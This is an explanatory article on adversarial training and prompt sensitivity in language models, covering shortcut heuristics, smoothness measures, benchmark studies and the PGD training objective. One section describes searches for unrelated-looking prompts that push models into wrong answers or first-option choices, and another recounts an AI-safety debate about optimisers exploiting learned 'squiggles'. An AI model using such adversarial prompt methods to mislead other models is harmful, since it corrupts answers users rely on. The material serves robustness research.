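# Adversarial training and the smoothness of learned heuristics in language models

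## What is a learned heuristic, and when is it smooth?

Adversarial training trains a model on altered versions of its inputs, chosen because they currently cause the model's worst performance. Much of the early work was on image classifiers. In language models, the method addresses the problem that a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another with the same meaning, because it has learned a rule that depends on wording, layout or how software splits text into pieces. Consistency training, a related method, trains a model to behave the same way on an input and on chosen variants of it. The definition of a small change to a text greatly affects whether either method makes such rules less sensitive to changes that should not matter, and whether the less sensitive model is better.

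### Text, tokens and probabilities

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Successive layers turn the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called hidden states, and the last layer computes the probabilities from these. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, for example to make it follow instructions or classify sentences.

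The function takes a sequence of tokens, which is not quite the same thing as text. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) writes x for a string of bytes and t for a token sequence that spells it. A standard tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, produces one "canonical" sequence per string, but the vocabulary permits exponentially many others. For example, "Hotwire a car" normally reaches the model as four tokens (Hot, wire, a, car), but the seven tokens H, ot, w, ire, a, c, ar spell the same characters. The paper measures a sequence's distance from the canonical one by the number of added tokens, here three. The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it. A model normally sees only the canonical sequence in pretraining, and nothing in this set-up forces it to respond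 the same way to two sequences that spell the same string.

### Rules that predict well

A heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule that a model has learned because it predicts well on the training data, whether or not the rule is valid in general. The running example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) pointed out that a model can get this right without working out who paid whom, by predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the same rule gives the wrong answer.

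A model may learn the word-overlap rule because it usually gives the right answer in training. In MNLI, a widely used training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right about nine times in ten where it applies. Even the contradicting examples are weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by adding a second shallow rule about negation and keeping the first. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that crowdworkers may have caused the imbalance by reusing a premise's words to save effort when they had to write a sentence that followed from it. Models trained on MNLI did behave as if they had learned the rule.

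An ordinary test set will not expose such a rule, because the rule works there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns position instead of shape. It scores well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes move. The paper reserves the word "shortcut" for rules that fail at out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. The broader usage, which also covers rules that hold up, is more convenient for studying what training does to a rule before anyone knows whether it is valid.

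Larger and more recent models also use heuristics. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that a model which answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense string with the same sequence of parts of speech. The model had learned to associate the sentence pattern with geography. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that in arithmetic, models often use a "bag-of-words" rule that ignores the order of operations even where order matters, which is similar to word overlap.

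These rules respond to superficial features, which are properties of a prompt that can change without changing its meaning or the right answer. One example is the choice between two synonyms. Some superficial features are representation-dependent, meaning that they lie in how the text is encoded rather than in its words. Examples include whether a question begins with "Question:" or "Q -", and whether "Hotwire" is split into two tokens or four.

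### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example, in the broadest sense, is any input constructed to make a model give a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this using an "oracle", an idealised human judge who assigns the true label to every input. Since nobody can consult the oracle millions of times during training, researchers usually work with a narrower definition. They start from an input x that the model classifies correctly and look for an x′ within distance ε of x on which the output differs. This definition assumes that every change of size ε or less is label-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the right answer. The perturbation set is the collection of changed inputs on which the model is trained to show good or unchanged behaviour.

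For images, a common perturbation set contains every picture whose pixels differ from the original by at most some small amount. Text can't be adjusted this gradually. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) notes that, without access to embeddings, the smallest possible change swaps one token for its nearest neighbour. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), which looks for prompts that keep working when reworded, defines a prompt's neighbourhood as everything within a fixed text distance of it. That distance may be based on the number of edited tokens, the embeddings of paraphrases, or simply whether some transformation, such as a change of style, turns one prompt into the other.

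Smoothness inherits this choice. For two inputs x and x′ it is the change in output divided by the distance between them:

|f(x) − f(x′)| / dist(x, x′)

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) calls a function L-locally Lipschitz at radius r if, for every x′ within distance r of x, each output changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The smaller L is, the smoother the function is around x.

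With invented numbers, a good model might give a probability of 0.99 that "The lawyer saw the actor" entails itself and 0.05 that it entails "The actor saw the lawyer". If distance counts replaced words, the two hypotheses are 2 apart, and the ratio of output change to distance is 0.94/2, or 0.47. If distance compares only which words occur, they are 0 apart and the ratio is infinite, so no model that gets both cases right can be smooth in that sense. In another hypothetical case, a new layout changes three tokens of a question and lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.5. The ratio is 0.1 per token, so the model looks smoother than in the first case, even though this change is entirely an error and the earlier one was correct. If distance measured differences in meaning, the two layouts would be 0 apart and this ratio would also be infinite.

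Pairs like the lawyer and the actor are easy to produce in bulk. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words, some of them paraphrases and some not, made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. A typical non-paraphrase pair is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

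One response is to choose a distance that is a proper metric. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the usual Lipschitz constant assumes real-valued inputs and so does not apply directly to text. It recommends the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. Researchers have trained text classifiers whose scores provably change by no more than one unit per character edit. But a proper metric need not follow meaning. Deleting "not" and the space after it can reverse a sentence's meaning with only four edits, while a faithful paraphrase can take fifty.

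Another response is to measure distance inside the model. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) proves a bound of this sort for processes whose logits (the scores that become probabilities) vary smoothly with the embedding of the context, up to an error ε:

KL(P(·|c) ‖ P(·|c′)) ≤ 2L ‖f_c − f_c′‖ + 4ε

The left side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the next-token distributions after contexts c and c′. The right side contains the distance between the embeddings of the two contexts. Contexts with nearby embeddings therefore get similar predictions. The bound doesn't usefully limit the difference in predictions when two contexts mean the same thing but have distant embeddings, which is where a heuristic about wording or layout would cause errors.

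Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a distance that follows meaning exactly is as hard as the original task. A distance is aligned in this sense if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that does not. With such a distance, one could label any new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, and would no longer need the model. In practice, every perturbation set is an approximation that tends to exclude some harmless changes or include some that alter the answer.

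### Smooth, invariant, selective, correct

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. No perturbation can change its answer, and its Lipschitz constant is zero under any distance, but it is useless. Yang and colleagues call a classifier robust at a point if its output stays the same throughout a surrounding ball, and "astute" there only if that output is also correct.

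Smoothness limits how fast the output changes per unit of distance. Invariance is stricter and doesn't depend on a distance. It requires the output to be identical across a stated set, such as all the tokenisations of one string. Some invariance is useful (an object recogniser should give the same answer wherever the object is in the picture), but a model can have too much of it. Tramèr and colleagues altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but models with excessive invariance still classified it as a 3. Another probe from Shaib and colleagues, "Where is Paris undefined?", is a rough counterpart in language, because the question no longer makes sense but still gets the answer "France".

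The word-overlap rule is too sensitive to some changes in a hypothesis and not sensitive enough to others. Reordering the words never changes the rule's prediction, even when it changes the meaning. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" breaks the overlap, so a model that relied strictly on the rule would abandon a correct prediction because of a synonym. Training on synonym swaps could fix this problem without making the model sensitive to word order.

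A model uses a cue selectively if it ignores the cue where it misleads and still uses it where it is informative. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two rivers is longer, and similar numerical comparisons. The models' choices were influenced by how well known each item was, which one the question mentioned first, and how closely the words were associated. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own numerical knowledge where it was more reliable. Models with 7 to 8 billion did not, and they performed worse than the larger models even where their knowledge was more accurate. Fame may be a reasonable guide to a river's length when a model knows nothing better, so forcing invariance to it could throw away useful information, whereas mention order presumably carries none.

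A classifier can be both smooth and correct if examples of different classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data there is a classifier that labels every example correctly and gives the same label everywhere within distance r of it, and that this classifier comes from a function with a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The function scores each class by the distance to its nearest member, divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. Four standard image datasets met the condition at the perturbation sizes then in use, apart from a handful of noisy or duplicate images. Text is less well separated when distance is measured in word edits. "I care" and "I don't care" are one edit apart, so r is at most one half, and the guarantee does not cover even a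 single arbitrary edit. A perturbation set for text therefore has to be defined by kinds of change, such as synonyms, layouts or tokenisations, rather than include everything within a radius.

### The dispute over "squiggles"

AI safety researchers also disagree about how far training can smooth a learned function. In 2018 the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued over Christiano's plan to build trustworthy systems by ordinary machine learning. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024) quotes both. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, meaning inputs that look typical but on which the system departs from what its makers intended. He thought a powerful optimiser would find them, and that "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not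 with any attainable amount. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both "adversarial training would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations".

Davis leans tentatively towards Christiano, and was most influenced by an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then searched for small changes to images that would still fool them. The changes they found also altered what people saw in the images, while random changes of the same size did not. This suggests that, at least on those images, the trained models had come to share some of the boundaries of human perception.

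Readers of the essay raised two objections that carry over to language. One reader objected that adversarial training has to specify the permitted attacks in advance and, in its standard form, assumes that any input close enough to a labelled example has the same label. That is often a fair approximation for pixels, but it fails for sentences in cases like the lawyer and the actor. Another reader doubted that the categories people care about have smooth boundaries, since a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business makes money. Davis answered that a boundary can exist and be learnable without being smooth, and that the worry is about artificial inputs on which an otherwise accurate model fails.

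Christiano hoped for a model that never fails catastrophically, which would not require an exact copy of the human boundary. The model could keep a very wide margin around dangerous actions and be conservative about anything irreversible.

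## How is sensitivity to superficial features measured?

Researchers check whether training has made a heuristic smoother by measuring how much a model's answers depend on superficial features. They usually write each test question in several versions that should have the same answer, and record which versions the model gets right. The same results can make the model look perfectly stable or completely unstable, depending on how researchers summarise them.

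Suppose a test has four questions, each in two formats:

| Question | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right |

The model's accuracy is 50% under both formats, so comparing accuracies shows no effect of format, even though every answer that is correct under one format is wrong under the other. For someone who only wants an answer to question 1, the format determines whether that answer is correct.

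### Six measures

Let s_ip be 1 if the model answers question i correctly under version p and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy under version p, A_p, is the average of s_ip over all N questions. P_ip is the model's probability distribution over possible answers to question i under version p. The same formulas apply whether the versions differ in layout, wording or tokenisation.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
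|---|---|---|
| Best-to-worst gap | max_p A_p − min_p A_p | 0 |
| Standard deviation across templates | SD_p(A_p) | 0 |
| Worst case over paraphrases | (1/N) Σ_i min_p s_ip | 0, against an average accuracy of 0.5 |
| Per-example variance | (1/N) Σ_i Var_p(s_ip) | 0.25, the highest possible |
| Divergence between output distributions | average of D(P_ip, P_ip′) | 1, if the model is certain of each answer and D is total variation distance |
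| Stability of model rankings | Spearman correlation of the rankings under p and p′ | needs more than one model |

A template is the fixed wording and layout around a question. The gap and the standard deviation average over questions first and compare templates afterwards, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The worst case and the per-example variance compare versions of each question before averaging, which prevents this cancellation. If every question has the same number of versions, the two kinds of variation add up:

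Var(s) = Var_i(s̄_i) + (1/N) Σ_i Var_p(s_ip)

The left side is the variance of all the scores. The first term on the right is the variance of the questions' average scores s̄_i, which reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second is the per-example variance. In the example, each question has an average score of 0.5, so the difficulty term is zero and the format accounts for all the variance. A model that got questions 1 and 2 right under both formats would have the same accuracy and gap, but difficulty would account for all its variance.

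Measures of correctness also miss a change from one wrong answer to another. A divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), detects that change and needs no answer key. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2025) proposes a simpler label-free measure for classification, which tracks how a model's predictions change across rephrasings. Some differences between raw outputs don't matter, however. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) give the example of a model that answers "three" to one phrasing of a sum and "3" to another. They recommend converting each response to a value the user cares about, then comparing the distributions of those values.

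The Spearman correlation between the model rankings from two templates is 1 − 6Σd_k²/(K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of models and d_k is the change in model k's rank. If two neighbours swap places in a ranking of four models, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.8. It stays at 1 if a bad template lowers every model's score by 20 points, so it is more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether any of them is reliable. *State of What Art?*, which evaluated 20 models, found that on one benchmark LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best instructions, but scored lower on average over many paraphrases. A developer who will choose one instruction and keep it may reasonably prefer to compare models on their best instructions.

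### FormatSpread and RobustAlpacaEval

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst prompt formats with a tool named FormatSpread. It uses a hand-written grammar to generate formats that have the same words but differ in separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap across several models was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. When the task was to classify stereotypes in short passages, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

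Ten random formats are unlikely to include the best and worst ones, so these gaps are lower bounds. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Testing hundreds of formats on every example takes a lot of compute, so FormatSpread keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from these estimates, tests the format with the highest draw on a few new examples, and updates that format's estimate. Halfway through its evaluations it switches to looking for the lowest accuracy. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true gap, whereas dividing the evaluations equally among the formats left an error of up to 4 points. A search over 320 formats found a median gap of 17.1 points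 for LLaMA-2-70B and a maximum of 87.6.

The same paper tests smoothness directly. Sclar and colleagues took sequences of three formats, each differing from the last by one small edit, and checked whether accuracy consistently rose or consistently fell along the sequence. It did in 32.4% of sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Format therefore seems to affect accuracy with almost no local regularity, although each accuracy came from only 250 examples, and sampling noise would also push the result towards chance.

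Users don't normally divide their requests into a template and an input, and they can't test many templates on a labelled dataset before asking a question, so Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reworded whole requests in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has ten paraphrases of each request, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked and corrected. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's response was better. Cao and colleagues took the worst and best scores for each request and averaged each set over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% overall, with 9.38% in the worst case and 54.86% in the best, a gap of 45.48 points.

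This gap isn't comparable to FormatSpread's, because FormatSpread chooses one best and one worst format for the whole dataset, while RobustAlpacaEval chooses the best and worst version of each request. In the four-question example, FormatSpread's method gives a gap of zero and RobustAlpacaEval's gives 100 points. The per-request gap also depends heavily on the number of versions. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it was 16.33 points with two versions of each request and 45.48 with all eleven.

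The gap between the best and worst of several attempts also reflects ordinary randomness. A model that ignores wording and gets each question right half the time by chance will almost always have at least one success and one failure in eleven attempts at a question, so its expected gap is 99.9 points. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with repeated runs on one unchanged prompt.

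Cao and colleagues also found that the worst phrasing was hard to predict. Only 2% of the worst phrasings were the same for all three Llama models. Neither the probability a model assigned to a prompt nor the model's hidden states reliably indicated how well it would respond. When asked which of two phrasings would help them answer better, models chose correctly between 50% and 53% of the time. Adversarial training therefore can't rely on a fixed list of bad prompts collected from another model, because the list would probably miss the worst prompts for the model being trained.

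### How much comes from the scoring?

Some apparent sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In likelihood scoring, a program compares the probabilities the model gives each possible answer, such as "A" or "B", and takes the highest as the model's choice. In rigid answer matching, the model writes a response and a program looks for an expected string. Suppose the correct answer is D, and one template leads the model to write "(D)" while another leads it to write out the text of option D. A program that accepts only "(D)" will record a change from right to wrong.

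Sclar and colleagues found that measured sensitivity to formatting depends on how answers are scored. When they required the beginning of the output to match the expected answer, 24% of single formatting edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they ranked the valid answers by probability.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested four open and three proprietary models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each. They scored the responses with the usual automatic methods where these existed, and also with an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and labels the response right or wrong. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences between templates.

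On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the automatic scorer recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was already 0.96 and the judge hardly changed it. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave similar results on ARC-Challenge.

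For the multiple-choice benchmarks, this experiment changed both the scoring method and what was scored. Likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers, while the judge grades a response that the model has written freely. A model may write good answers under every template and still assign badly distorted probabilities to the bare option labels under some of them. This distortion is a real defect for someone who uses those probabilities directly, for example in a classifier, but the results show that it is a poor guide to what a chat user would experience.

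The headline figures also make the rankings look more stable than they were. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average rank correlation with the judge was 0.90 for all seven models but only 0.50 for the four open ones. Including models that are much better than the rest raises the correlation, because templates rarely move them below the others.

Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but substantial variation remained on individual questions. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which they took as further evidence that templates have little effect. But on the other 27%, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. This proportion was 12% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions,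 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA.

### Measurements of recent models

Recent models show the same pattern. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. The made-up words contain no information about the answer. If s_i0 is the probability that the model answers question i correctly without them, and s_ij is the probability with passage j, their measure of instability is:

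Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

INS = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

M is the number of passages, here ten. A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses. The probabilities were estimated from 20 responses with the added text and 20 without it, all marked by an LLM. Two groups of 20 responses would differ somewhat even if the added text had no effect. To correct for this, the average difference between random groups of responses to the unchanged questions was subtracted.

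| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Mistral Large 3 lost only 3 percentage points on average on GPQA but more than 50 points on its worst tenth of questions. These results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so a few ambiguous questions don't explain the results.

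The instability formula averages over the ten passages before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can still cancel. If a model normally gets a question right half the time, but always gets it right after five of the passages and always gets it wrong after the other five, Δ_i is zero. Per-example variance across passages would reveal the effect.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used variance in models' scores to measure sensitivity. They altered six benchmarks with typos, deleted function words, split and merged words, extra spaces, quotation marks, blank lines and paraphrases. The October 2026 version gives the largest loss of accuracy as 12% in its abstract and about 21% in its conclusion. The alterations accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models' scores and more than a quarter in commercial models' scores.

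Prompt changes can account for a large share of the variance even when they change few answers. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right under both of two prompts, and gets each of the other two right under only one prompt. The prompts account for about half of the variance, because the questions vary so little in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues found that their alterations accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them.

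A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. Without worked examples in the prompt, padding prompts with quotation marks or blank lines gave a rank correlation between 0.63 and 0.67, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave one between 0.87 and 0.91. The study used the benchmarks' usual evaluation procedures, so the objection from Hua and colleagues may apply to some of these figures.

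Alterations had larger effects when combined. Applying two in a row to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and their order mattered. Testing one random alteration at a time can therefore greatly understate the worst case, even without a deliberate search for bad prompts.

Romanou and colleagues also used an LLM judge to check whether their alterations preserved the right answer. Among 2,400 altered questions from the four riskiest kinds of alteration, the judge found only five that no longer had enough information for the original answer. These failures came from changes such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" in a description of a quantity. Some alterations were large, though. The default setting for typos selects each word with a probability of one half, which changes many characters or tokens, although a person can often still read the question.

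### Instability without a change in the answer

A model may arrive at the same answer in different ways under two templates. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, try to measure this by splitting the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from sets of words. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, where the two words together have an effect that neither has alone. They calculate the interaction I_S for a set of words S by masking words and recording the model's score v:

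I_S = Σ_{S′⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|S′|} v(x_{S′})

Here x_{S′} is the input with only the words in S′ left unmasked. For two words, this is the score with both present, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. The authors then compare the interactions under templates T and T′. For each interaction that is large enough under at least one of them, they calculate:

|I_S(T) − I_S(T′)| / ((|I_S(T)| + |I_S(T′)|)/2)

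Interaction-based prompt sensitivity is the average of this ratio over interactions, questions and pairs of templates, after rescaling the interactions. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" lowered the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, a ratio of about 0.03. It lowered the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.518 to −0.059, a ratio of 2, which is the maximum.

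Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions either reversed sign or at least doubled or halved in size. This could be an early sign of errors on other questions, but the measure may exaggerate the problem. Any change of sign gives the maximum ratio, so an interaction that moves from slightly above the threshold to slightly below zero counts as much as a complete reversal. The calculation also relies on the model's behaviour on masked sentences, which users don't normally write.

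Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and when prompts included worked examples. It was also lower in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and improved much less.

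Other measures give different results for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that instability on MMLU was higher in the fine-tuned models than in their base models, both for Qwen3.5-9B (6.3 points against 3.7) and for Gemma 4 12B (8.4 against 6.7). The two papers studied different changes (template edits in one, irrelevant text in the other) and measured different quantities, so both could be right. A claim that a kind of training reduces sensitivity needs to specify the change and the measure.

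### Searching for extreme prompts

FormatSpread searches within a fixed grammar, so its formats keep the same wording. A freer search can find stronger effects, but it is less clear that the prompts are equivalent. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that look unrelated to a task but still change a model's performance on it. One model wrote 24 candidates based on things like personas, rituals and tone, and a filter rejected any that contained words on a banned list for the task, such as "equation" for mathematics. The authors tested the rest, kept the best five, asked the same model for variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They chose the final prompt using separate validation questions.

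With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% with a standard instruction to think step by step and 68.0% with PromptWizard, a method that optimises prompts for the task. Qwen3.5-0.8B showed no such advantage, scoring 42.7% with the unrelated prompts and 43.8% with the step-by-step instruction. The prompts still told the model to answer the question directly, so part of the improvement may come from the form of the responses rather than better reasoning.

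Similar searches found prompts that made models give wrong answers, choose the first option, or return even or prime numbers. These prompts often worked better than a direct command such as "Always pick the first answer". But in the search for wrong answers, the generator was told to evoke misdirection, and the search for first-option prompts used themes of primacy. A prompt about misdirection gives the model some reason to think the user wants a misleading answer. The more freely a search can change a prompt, the more likely it is to change the request itself, and a word filter can't rule this out. Adversarial training on such prompts could teach a model to ignore instructions it should follow.

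### Checking that the model still responds to meaning

A model that produced the same output for every prompt would show no sensitivity on any of these measures. A test therefore also needs prompts that should get different answers. Kunievsky and Evans require the distance between the model's response distributions to be at most some tolerance ε when two prompts express the same intent, and greater than ε when they express different intents.

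To measure how far models meet these conditions, they wrote 24 estimation tasks in areas such as personal finance and travel. Each task had 12 sets of input values, which count as different intents, and 10 paraphrases made by translating the prompt through a series of languages and back into English. They sampled 25 responses to each prompt from five Llama and Gemma models. They then divided the variance of the responses into three shares that add up to one: the share due to intent (IS), the share due to phrasing (AS), and the remaining variation between responses to the same prompt. Their overall index combines the first two:

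ICI = 2 · MVS · IS / (MVS + IS), where MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

In a hypothetical example, intent accounts for 20% of the variance in one model's responses and phrasing for 5%. In a second model, intent accounts for 50% and phrasing for 25%. The first model is less sensitive to phrasing by any of the earlier measures, but it has a lower index (0.32 versus 0.57) because most of the variation in its responses has nothing to do with the request.

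The actual results were similar. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest Llama models and about 50% in the three larger ones. Phrasing accounted for little of the variance in the small models and more in the larger ones, so a test that only used paraphrases would have favoured the small models. Kunievsky and Evans don't require the answers to be correct. A model whose tax estimates fell whenever income rose could still get a high score, so the index has to be used alongside accuracy. The index also doesn't test selectivity. Testing that requires prompts where the same cue is sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading.

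## How does adversarial training make a model's output smoother?

How smooth adversarial training makes a model, and in which directions, depends on what the search for harmful changes is allowed to alter. It also depends on whether training penalises only wrong answers or any change in the answer.

### The objective and the algorithm

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how far the model's output on input x is from the right answer y. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem for image classifiers:

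min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data, δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model to resist it. If the objective is close to zero, almost no permitted change can make the model err on that data.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes. For each batch of examples, the algorithm does the following:

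1. Start from a small random perturbation inside the permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient at the perturbed input and move a short step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the perturbation has left the permitted set, project it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are complete.
5. Compute the loss at the final perturbed input and update the model's parameters to lower it.

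When each input number may change by at most ε, steps 2 and 3 amount to δ ← Π_S(δ + α·sign(∇L)), where α is the step size and Π_S is the projection.

Step 5 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a step down the gradient at an exact maximiser also lowers the maximum. Its conditions don't hold in practice, because real networks have kinks and the search finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The attacks ended at widely separated perturbations with very similar losses. This suggests that a gradient search rarely misses a much worse point, although the experiment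 can't rule out isolated ones.

Adversarial training can fail if the search for adversarial examples is weak. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. With large ε, networks trained against it learned to handle the narrow range of examples it produces but had no robustness to PGD. Networks trained against PGD did much better. On handwritten digits, their accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, while an ordinary network fell to 6.4% under the single-step method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, so training still fell far short of the guarantee that a zero loss would give.

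### The linear case

A linear classifier shows what adversarial training does to a learned rule. The classifier multiplies each input feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score w·x, and outputs the score's sign, +1 or −1. If the true label y is also +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the output is correct.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). The attacker wants this to be as negative as possible while keeping the size of δ at or below ε. The lowest value is −ε‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of size at most 1. This gives:

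min_{‖δ‖≤ε} y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. The maximum norm limits the change to each feature separately, and its dual is the sum of the absolute weights. The Euclidean norm limits the straight-line distance, and is its own dual. For w = (2, 1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.5, the original margin is 3:

| Limit on the perturbation | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of w | New margin |
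|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | (−0.5, −0.5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Euclidean norm | (−0.45, −0.22) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1.88 |

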